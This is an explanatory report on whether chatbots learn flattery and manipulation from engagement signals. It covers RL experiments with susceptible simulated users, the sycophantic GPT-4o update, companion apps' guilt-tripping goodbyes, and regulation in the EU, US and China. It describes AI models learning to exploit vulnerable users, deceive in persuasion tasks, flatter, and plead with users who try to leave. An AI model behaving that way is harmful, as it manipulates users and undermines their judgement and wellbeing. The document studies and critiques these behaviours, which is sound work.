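In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models in three of the settings from Williams and colleagues, with half the simulated users susceptible. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited susceptible users less. Safety training seems to be the reason, because two medium-sized models without it did about as badly as the smallest models with it.

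This partly conflicts with the earlier result. Williams and colleagues picked the best- and worst-rated conversations from a large batch, so a rare harmful reply that earned a high rating could strongly influence training. Eshuijs and colleagues compared a few replies to the same message, which makes a rare reply less likely to appear and spread.

However, larger models were more exploitative in the advice and political settings. The therapy chatbot had a role that called for caution, and its instructions explicitly described the susceptible users as vulnerable. The advice chatbot had to infer susceptibility from how people wrote. When Eshuijs and colleagues gave the advice chatbot the therapist's role and the explicit descriptions, and removed the differences in writing style, the results came close to those in the therapy setting. Larger models seem to heed a clear warning that someone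 is vulnerable, though chatbots rarely get one about real users. Larger models are also better at noticing a validation-seeking tone and using it.

The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the study doesn't show which tendency would be stronger in today's best chatbots.

Training on an audience's choices can also encourage deception outside conversation. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and learned from the ones that simulated audiences preferred. Harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and behaviour, even though the models had been instructed to stay truthful. The exception was one model's social media posts, where false claims fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%. Real people preferred one trained model's sales pitches to the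 original model's 56% of the time, so its persuasive skill carried over from the simulation. That test covered only sales, where the share of pitches that misrepresented the product had risen from 2.3% to 2.6%.

### Reasons to doubt that this happens in practice

All the experiments that found learned manipulation used simulated users. A researcher who instructs a language model to reward bad advice partly determines the result, and real people may penalize such advice more than the simulated users do.

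*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to real conversations in which the chatbot risked undermining their judgement. The ratings covered whole conversations, though, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted flattering models more, and warned that their positive feedback could make future models more flattering.

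A stronger objection is that real engagement signals are noisy. People may stop replying for reasons unrelated to what the chatbot said, such as their train arriving. Irvine and colleagues found that merely adding a one-second delay before each reply shortened conversations by 3%. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on feedback from real conversations improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one.

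Meta had similar trouble with its characters. Nie and colleagues call user signals "inherently noisy" and relied mainly on trained annotators to judge which replies were more engaging. They used only two of the user signals they tried, continued chatting and thumbs-ups, and only to select training examples. Optimizing too hard against a reward model also backfired. The reward model scored the twelfth version's replies above its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, but real users chatted 2.9% less deeply with it. Meta now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning.

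This noise limits manipulation as well as improvement, since training can't exploit a weakness that the noise hides. But it protects users less when a company has millions of conversations, because random errors tend to average out at that scale, while a consistent preference for flattery would remain.

Developers also reward other qualities, such as accuracy and safety. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta did this for its general assistant, Meta AI. Users can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about one in a thousand. Meta trained a reward model to predict the hearts and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, giving hearts a small weight raised the number of hearts by 9.7%, and tripling that weight raised it by 28%. The tone of the replies became more "positive and bubbly". Helpfulness and safety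 scores fell somewhat, so the other rewards limited the side effects but did not eliminate them.

The chatbot also learned to end its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" when training put too much weight on hearts. People often use a heart to close a conversation warmly, so saying goodbye was presumably an easy way to earn one. This tactic is harmless and might even lead people to stop chatting sooner. But nobody at Meta had asked for it, and the chatbot learned it from real users' reactions even though it was also rewarded for helpfulness and safety. OpenAI likewise blamed a flattering 2025 update to GPT-4o on too much weight given to short-term feedback.

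Some researchers want chatbots to learn more directly from users. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) argues for deployed models that keep updating themselves from their own conversations. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a way to learn from the user's next message, but notes that the method doesn't by itself separate benign from adversarial signals. A chatbot that kept updating this way could learn a new manipulative tactic between inspections.

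However, a manipulative reply alone isn't enough to identify its cause. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that companion apps often send manipulative messages when users try to leave, but it doesn't establish whether these come from optimisation, the developers' instructions or side effects of fine-tuning. If a developer wrote the tactic into the instructions, the case is much closer to Nexon's, and an investigator could find the instruction.

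## What deployed chatbots have been found to do

In the Nexon case, investigators showed that the company had cut the odds of its cubes and had told players that nothing had changed. A comparable case against the maker of a chatbot would need evidence that:

- the chatbot flatters, pressures or misleads people
- this keeps them talking or brings them back
- the chatbot learned to do it from engagement signals
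- the company did not tell users

Outsiders can study a chatbot's behaviour and its effect on people by talking to the chatbot and recruiting volunteers. They can rarely find out how the chatbot learned the behaviour, because that requires training records. The main exception is a ChatGPT update that went wrong so publicly that OpenAI explained how it had trained the model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

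On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and by the next day everyone had it. Users quickly complained about its flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that when one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

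OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score whether a reply is, for example, correct, safe or helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including one to the model's memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply two points higher. Training favours honesty if the thumbs signal has less than a third of the total weight, and flattery if it has more. Several small changes that each look harmless can therefore combine to make training favour flattery.

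Before release, the new version did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, but none of the evaluations the company required for a release tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who got the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test than to the testers' impressions, and released it.

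Return visits were among the numbers OpenAI looked at when it A/B tested the update, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them to a handful. In the A/B test, users preferred the replies of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users, but OpenAI released it anyway. In its own accounts, OpenAI says only that it looks at "usage patterns", among other things, in A/B tests.

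Engagement signals could therefore have shaped the update twice, first through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, then through return visits when OpenAI chose a version. Choosing among a handful of finished models is a crude kind of optimisation, but it can still favour flattery that nobody asked for.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the update had failed. That night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot gets before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which staff called GG, and this took about a day. OpenAI went back to GG because it did not want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding, but GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people having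 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though such cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

GG's flattery also complicates OpenAI's explanation, because the new thumbs signal can't have caused it if the signal arrived with HH. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, says the company also trains its models on signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down, so user feedback may have contributed to both versions. Neither account compares the same model trained with and without this feedback.

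This is still the best evidence that engagement signals have made a deployed chatbot more sycophantic, because the company that holds the training records partly blames those signals. The evidence that flattery raised engagement is weaker. People came back to HH more often, but the versions differed in more than flattery, including in their ability in science and coding.

Altman announced the update publicly on X as an improvement in intelligence and personality. OpenAI later admitted that its release notes included too little about the changes, and it explained the new thumbs signal only after the rollback. It said it had expected the update to be fairly subtle. Nothing in its accounts suggests that it wanted a flattering model and concealed this, which makes the case very different from Nexon's.

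Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In August 2025 it switched the default model to GPT-5, which validated users less.

Some users wanted the old model back. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for a time, then announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users were still using it every day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true number was probably higher, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report hundreds of millions of daily users. The model's flattery had been public knowledge for nine months by then, but this had evidently not stopped these people from using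 it.

### What companions do when users say goodbye

Makers of AI companions have a more direct reason to prolong conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* examined the moment when a user tries to leave. The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with an older chatbot, Cleverbot, and in about 12% of those in two newer collections. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye.

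The researchers then tested six companion apps. A language model played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, after which the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people judged which ones were manipulative:

| App | Manipulative replies |
| --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
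| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4% leaves out Flourish. The average across all six apps is 31.2%. No real users took part in this test, although the paper's summary calls the messages "real farewells".

Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, sold no premium extras at the time. Its result of zero in 200 suggests a true rate below about 1.5%, which shows that a companion app can let users leave. The result doesn't show that commercial motives explain the other apps' replies, because Flourish also has a different role, as a "wellness buddy" rather than a fictional lover or villain.

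The researchers tested whether such replies keep people chatting by having 1,161 adults talk with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones taken from the apps, and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 Americans read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

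| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Time stayed | Messages sent | Intent to stop using the app, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Refuses to let the user go | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
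| Says the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

(Another 3.2% of manipulative replies ignored the goodbye, and some replies fitted more than one category.)

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. The paper describes the largest effect as a 14-fold increase, but this is an increase in the number of messages, from a baseline of about a quarter of a message per person. The most effective reply, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," added 82 seconds. The researchers read a sample of the conversations that continued after this reply, and in all of them the person wanted to know what the thing was. A second experiment found that the reply worked just as well after five minutes of chat as after 15.

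Across all five manipulative replies, three-quarters of the people who kept chatting said again that they wanted to leave, so some of the extra engagement came from people trying to end the conversation. Enjoyment did not keep people there, and many were just being polite. Some offered to come back later even when the companion chatbot wrote that it was grabbing them by the arm.

The three most forceful replies made people significantly more inclined to stop using the app. The hint and the "leaving already?" reply did not, even though people rated both as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tested these replies on its users would have a reason to drop the forceful ones and keep the hint. But the participants were judging an imaginary app, and nobody has shown whether real users quit over such replies. The experiments also did not measure trust.

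In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, a ChatGPT model, to end fewer responses with phrases such as "you'll never believe", according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update*. Users had complained that these endings were there to drive engagement, and some said they had stopped using ChatGPT. OpenAI's release notes presented the update as an improvement in tone. They confirm that the model used such endings, but not that it learned to do so from engagement signals or that the endings kept anyone chatting.

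### Pleas, prizes and daily rewards

Some companion apps also borrow features from mobile games. For *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues recorded scripted sessions with Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025 and noted 276 instances of dark patterns, with many in every app. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for opening the app each day, and users could reach higher levels in their relationship with a character. Linky also had gacha games in which users could spend the currency.

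The researchers also told the characters that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply, while Replika's and Linky's asked why they wanted to leave. Rauh and colleagues caution that these single messages show only that such replies occur. Intent is easier to see behind the daily rewards, because somebody has to design and build them, whereas a chatbot can produce a plea that nobody planned. The study did not measure whether the rewards or the pleas kept people in the app.

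For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. Participants described companions that followed every answer with another question, repeatedly asked for reassurance and sent jealous notifications. General-purpose chatbots did some of this too. When one man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better.

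In the most extreme case, a Character.AI companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to end the relationship. The companion was user-made and based on a book character with a mental illness, but the woman did not know the book. The threat frightened her and made her reluctant to try another AI relationship.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that these systems are designed to hold on to users, but their evidence comes from what the chatbots wrote, not from how the companies built them. The study also can't show how common such experiences are, because its participants came mainly from online communities.

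### Where the behaviour comes from

The evidence for these cases is very uneven:

| Case | Behaviour | Effect on engagement | Origin in engagement signals | Concealment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI admitted it | More daily returns, perhaps for other reasons | Probable, at least in part | OpenAI explained the new signal only after the rollback |
| Companions' replies to goodbyes | Found in five of six apps | Shown in experiments, but not in the apps | Unknown | Users see the plea but not the reason for it |
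| ChatGPT's teaser endings | OpenAI acknowledged them | Unknown | Unknown | Users see the teaser but not the reason for it |
| Pleas and jealousy in the 2026 studies | Individual examples | Not measured | Unknown, and one character's description suggests another cause | Users see the plea but not the reason for it |

Role-play could explain many of the companions' replies. The farewell study used randomly chosen popular characters in PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and a character written as a possessive boyfriend may well try to stop the user from leaving. The two apps with the highest rates are among these three. Engagement could still matter even if no model is trained to increase it. Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot reward people with in-app currency for creating popular characters, so if clingy characters attract more use, creators have a reason to write more of them.

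Chatbots also imitate the human writing they learned from, in which people often protest when someone they love leaves. The most common tactic in the apps was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, as a polite host does when saying "You're leaving already?" to a guest.

Flattery can come from ordinary preference training, in which people compare replies and the chatbot learns to write the kind they prefer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* cites research from 2023 that linked sycophancy to this training. A developer can therefore produce a flattering chatbot without using any data on how long people stay or whether they return. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic already had a test for sycophancy in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

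Chai's result doesn't support the theory that engagement training causes manipulative goodbyes. In a 2023 paper, the company published a method for picking the replies most likely to keep people talking, yet in the 2025 test its app had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that had any. The app may have changed between the paper and the test.

The extra time is also small. Suppose that 12% of conversations include a goodbye, that 37.4% of goodbyes get a manipulative reply, and that each such reply adds 40 seconds, which is roughly the average in the experiment after weighting the tactics by how common they were in the apps. The average conversation then gets longer by

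0.12 × 0.374 × 40 ≈ 1.8 seconds

Manipulative goodbyes add very little to total use, so a company that compared whole versions of its chatbot by time spent would hardly notice their effect. But some reward models, such as Meta's and Chai's, score each reply separately by predicting whether the user will send another message. Most people send nothing after a neutral goodbye, so a reply that provokes even an annoyed answer would score unusually well. Training with such models could therefore favour manipulative goodbyes.

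### What OpenAI says about engagement

OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

Frequent use is a sensible way to judge a coding assistant, but it is less convincing for a confidant. OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab cautions that this is a correlation, and unhappy people may chat more. Either way, frequent use doesn't show that someone is better off. Averages can also hide the people most at risk. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

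OpenAI's later decisions have been mixed. ChatGPT now encourages people to take breaks during long sessions. But in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In a December memo, Altman called for "better use of user signals". Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* interpreted this as a plan to boost engagement even at the risk of more sycophancy. The phrase alone doesn't establish that, because a company can also use feedback to find and penalise flattery. The target for daily users is not a reward signal in training either, though it may influence which version of a model the company releases.

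OpenAI remained under commercial pressure in 2026. ChatGPT had missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and OpenAI was struggling to keep subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). DT Next's *High-wire act* reported that the company was also building advertising products inside ChatGPT. Advertising could make long conversations more profitable for OpenAI, because each extra message can be another chance to show an ad. Someone on a fixed monthly subscription pays the same however much they chat, while OpenAI pays for the computing power behind every reply, so it has little reason to prolong a conversation with a subscriber who will come back anyway.

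## Laws on manipulative chatbots, 2024 to 2026

A ban on deceiving customers, like the one South Korea used against Nexon, may not apply to a chatbot company that never mentions how it trains its product. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, directly bans some kinds of manipulation by AI systems.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the Act has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To use Article 5(1)(a) against a chatbot, an authority would have to prove four things:

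- The chatbot uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

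Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The authority must prove exploitation of the vulnerability, distortion of behaviour, and significant harm, but it doesn't have to identify a manipulative technique. Children qualify by age, but loneliness and grief are not on the list, so a lonely adult might have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

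The Act covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that was nobody's objective, although the word "purposefully" seems to exempt a company whose chatbot learned manipulation by accident. The Act's recitals state that the company need not have intended any harm. The European Commission went further in its guidelines of February 2025, writing that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending this, for example because a model can game training on human feedback. Williams and colleagues found this kind of learning in experiments with simulated users. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which could still read "purposefully" more strictly.

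Material distortion is harder to prove. In the experiment on companion chatbots' replies to goodbyes, a hint that people would miss something kept them for an extra 82 seconds. An authority would have to show that the hint not only changed what people did but also impaired their ability to make an informed decision, and someone who stays to be polite knows what they are doing. The case is stronger if the chatbot hints at news it doesn't have, because the user then stays for a false reason.

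The hardest requirement to meet is significant harm. Losing 82 seconds once is not enough, although the Act's recitals allow for harm that accumulates over time. Someone who said goodbye twice a day and lost 82 seconds each time would lose about 17 hours a year, if the trick kept working. Even that might not count as significant unless the person also lost sleep or saw less of their friends.

The flattering GPT-4o update comes closer, because some people had mental health crises while using ChatGPT. An authority would only have to show that flattery made such harm reasonably likely, but the reported cases alone can't establish that. The consumer organisation BEUC calls the AI Act's safeguards "feeble" in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026).

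### The EU KIDS Act and emotional dependency

In May, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted in a paper for the European Parliament's research service that the EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions. On 17 September, the Commission proposed one for minors as part of the EU KIDS Act. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors (Euractiv, *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*). The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text.

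Article 14 of the proposal would require companies to avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Companies would have to assess the risks before release, and all but small companies would have to keep monitoring them afterwards. Companies couldn't automatically switch on a chatbot built into a social network or a game, or encourage minors to use it.

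These duties would apply to general chatbots as well as companions. According to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, this means the proposal's separate definitions of the two have little legal significance. The shared duties seem sensible, since people confide in ChatGPT too. A study by the Virginia Division of Legislative Services (2026) similarly found no meaningful policy distinction between "AI companions" and other chatbots that people happen to use for companionship.

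Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the proposal would apply to any covered service that people in the EU can use, wherever the company is based. Galissaire (2026) writes in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that companies would have to apply the protections to every user unless an age check has shown that the user is over 18. The authorities that enforce the AI Act would also enforce the chatbot duties.

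Roeingh's main criticism is that nobody knows how to test for dependency. A companion chatbot might remember that a child was lonely yesterday, tell the child that it missed them, and invite them to come back to talk. Each message looks harmless, but over months the child may come to rely on the chatbot instead of other people. The same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, and some attachment makes a companion comforting.

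Detecting rare harms also requires large trials. Suppose a new version of a chatbot would double the share of users with signs of heightened emotional attachment from 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, to 0.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a one-sided 5% test, a company would need about 12,000 users in each group. The trial would also have to run long enough for attachment to form and finish before release. A company that ran a smaller trial could miss the increase and truthfully report that it had found no significant increase in dependency.

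Roeingh also points out that Article 14 doesn't expressly address how companies train their models, although training can produce the agreeable, human-like replies that encourage attachment. A company could comply by removing a character's declarations of love and still train the underlying model to keep people talking.

The proposal's limit on memory would do more to hinder targeting. By default, a chatbot couldn't use anything from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. For example, a chatbot that had no record of a child's suicidal thoughts could respond badly the next day. The limit would make it harder for a chatbot to learn which children respond to flattery, though it could still pick up clues within a single conversation. Zhang and colleagues found that a chatbot that couldn't tell its users apart learned to validate everyone more, so limiting memory may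 spread manipulation more evenly instead of preventing it.

Children under 13 could use chatbots only if a parent enabled access, but parents may not know enough about their children's use to supervise it. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a survey of French families in which 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, but only 26% of parents thought their children did. Sixteen percent of this age group regularly used AI companions, most of which don't allow users under 13. Among teenage users of companions, 59% said they spent more time on them than they wanted to, compared with 45% for general-purpose chatbots. Galissaire cautions that this is not evidence of addiction.

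### Applying the Digital Fairness Act to a chatbot

The proposed Digital Fairness Act could protect adults as well. Its Article 10 would ban deceptive or manipulative online interfaces without requiring proof of significant harm. EU law already has a similar ban, but it covers only online platforms and has exceptions that the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog says Article 10 would remove.

Under the proposal, continuing to use a service counts as a decision, so a companion chatbot that pleads with a user to stay could break the rule even if the user never paid. The argument that an interface is only buttons and menus is weaker for a chatbot than for a game's difficulty, because a chatbot interacts with its users by writing sentences.

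Targeted manipulation is also a problem for consumer law, which generally asks how a practice affects an average consumer. A chatbot could manipulate a susceptible 2% of its users while treating the average user honestly. A separate test for vulnerable groups currently covers people who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. Article 5(3) of the proposal would add "any specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair someone's judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome this as recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. The addition would probably protect a recently bereaved user, whom the AI Act's list leaves out.

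The current directive also requires that the company could have foreseen the effect on the vulnerable group. The excuse that a company had no idea its chatbot would learn to exploit grieving people has become less convincing since Williams and colleagues published their experiments on targeting in 2024.

The proposal also has a rule for AI agents, software that can make contracts for its user. If the agent's provider gets paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the seller, Article 26 would require the agent to disclose this and ask the user for confirmation each time. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a duty of loyalty. Under this rule, an agent funded by subscriptions rather than commissions could buy things without asking.

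A company whose chatbot flatters someone into staying has a similar conflict of interest, since it gains from a conversation that the user might be better off ending. But the chatbot isn't proposing a contract, so Article 26 wouldn't require any disclosure.

### What California enacted and what it dropped

American states have mostly begun by requiring companies to disclose that their chatbots are not human. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires companies to tell users this at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts.

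California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, has similar provisions. A company must disclose that its companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must publish its procedure for responding to suicidal users. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must try to prevent sexually explicit content and remind the user every three hours to take a break. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

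An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as a loot box does, or from encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed this requirement before they passed the bill, so descriptions of the early drafts can give the false impression that California bans chatbots from maximising engagement.

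On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed another law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), the law requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give all users the protections meant for minors.

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts three states with companion laws in force by September and nine more whose laws take effect in 2027. Common provisions are disclosure that the chatbot is AI, protection of minors, crisis procedures, and bans on chatbots posing as licensed professionals. Washington's law also requires measures against manipulative engagement techniques aimed at minors, such as simulating loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave.

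### New York bans specific behaviour

New York's governor signed a second, much stricter law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. It lists twelve categories of unsafe features that companies may not offer to minors or to anyone whose age they haven't checked. Besides obvious dangers such as encouraging suicide, the list covers simulated emotions, flattery, personal opinions and the use of what a child confided earlier, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026). The sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users cast them aside, making the users feel guilty so that they keep chatting.

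The law also covers most general chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) explains that a customer-service chatbot is exempt only if it can't discuss anything else. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

A ban on specific behaviour is easier to enforce than the EU's proposed duty to avoid dependency. An investigator can pose as a 14-year-old, say goodbye 200 times and count the guilt-tripping replies, as researchers did with companion apps. The attorney general wouldn't have to prove that the replies kept anyone chatting, or that the chatbot had learned to send them from engagement signals.

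But a list can miss new tactics, like the nudges that replaced the booking chatbot's lies in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. A chatbot trained to prolong conversations could switch from feigning sadness to ending its replies with teasers, which might not fit any of the twelve categories. Flattery is also hard to define. Praising a good essay is part of a tutor's job, and a company that feared a fine might make its chatbot discouraging to the children who most need praise.

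### The FTC's questions and the bills in Congress

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked, among other things, how they make money from user engagement, how they generate replies, and how they test for harm before and after release. The FTC can use such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It does not appear to have published its findings, so it may have learned a good deal about engagement training that users have not been told.

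Members of Congress have proposed several laws on chatbots, none of which appears to have passed:

- The CHATBOT Act would require children under 13 to use a family account, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*.
- The US Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would require safety by design and independent audits.
- A House bill would make developers regularly assess whether their chatbots foster emotional dependence, as Whitford (2026) reported in July.
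- The US House of Representatives' *Conversational AI Services Act* would require a permanent notice that the service is AI, or a reminder every three hours, if users might otherwise think they were talking to a human.
- The Youth AI Privacy Act would ban features designed to create compulsive use when a company knows that the user is a minor, according to congress.wiki's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

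The last of these, in the text published by GovInfo, also warns that the way a company trains a chatbot could lead it to subtly steer users towards certain products. Such advertising would be harder to recognise than a banner ad, because no single sentence would have to be an advertisement.

Most of these bills concern children, and some critics think even those go too far. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues that parental controls suit families' different needs better than bans or sweeping restrictions. The think tank has a point, since one 16-year-old may benefit from a companion chatbot that would harm another. But a parent can't set a sensible limit on flattery without knowing that the company trained the chatbot on users' approval.

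The British government also plans an age limit for chatbots designed for sexual role-play and says it will restrict "similar intimate functionalities" for under-18s on other chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality a Phrase Defining the Next Year of AI Regulation*.

### China's rule on what a company may aim for

China's approach comes closest to regulating the training objective. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on human-like AI services in December 2025, and the final version reportedly took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft barred companies from designing services with the goal of replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction and dependence. It also prohibited emotional traps that lead people into unreasonable decisions. The final version may have changed some of this wording.

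More concrete parts of the draft required companies to tell users that they were talking to AI and to remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Companion services also had to offer an easy way to exit and could not obstruct users who wanted to leave. Most of the manipulative goodbyes found in Western companion apps would probably have been illegal under these rules.

The draft also required companies to get a user's separate consent before training models on that user's conversations. This could reduce the engagement signals companies collect, but it wouldn't necessarily stop them from learning what keeps people talking. If a service has millions of users, a small share who consent may be enough.

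A ban on a design goal is hard to enforce because no sensible company will state in writing that it wants users to become dependent. It can set a target for return visits and say, as OpenAI does, that people come back because the product is useful. Investigators would then have to examine the training data and reward models to find out what the company had optimised for. A rule that named specific signals, such as a ban on training companions to predict whether the user will send another message, would be easier to check.

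### Who has to disclose engagement training

The laws and proposals differ most in what they regulate, and each approach leaves companies some room:

| What the rule regulates | Main examples | What a company could still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether users know it is AI | SB 243, New York's 2025 law | Train a clearly labelled chatbot to prolong conversations |
| What chatbots may do with minors | S9051B, Adam's Law, the KIDS Act (proposed) | Use the same tactics on adults who have proved their age |
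| Harmful or manipulative effects | AI Act, Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Use tactics whose effects an authority can't prove |
| The company's design goals | China's draft measures | Pursue engagement and describe it as usefulness |

None of these measures appears to require companies to tell users that they trained a chatbot on engagement signals or chose between versions by comparing return visits. A notice that a chatbot is AI doesn't disclose either practice. The authorities might learn of them from the KIDS Act's risk assessments, depending on what companies have to include. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update voluntarily, and only after users had noticed the flattery.

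## What disclosure and testing could show about a chatbot

South Korea's regulator can check a loot box by comparing the company's published probability with its records of draws. A company could publish a similar figure for a chatbot, such as the share of replies that flatter the user, but the figure would depend on who was chatting and what they asked. For example, a chatbot could flatter a susceptible 2% of users in 80% of its replies to them and never flatter anyone else. If everyone chats equally often, the overall rate is 1.6%. The company could truthfully publish that number, and the susceptible users couldn't tell from it that the rate in their own conversations was 80%.

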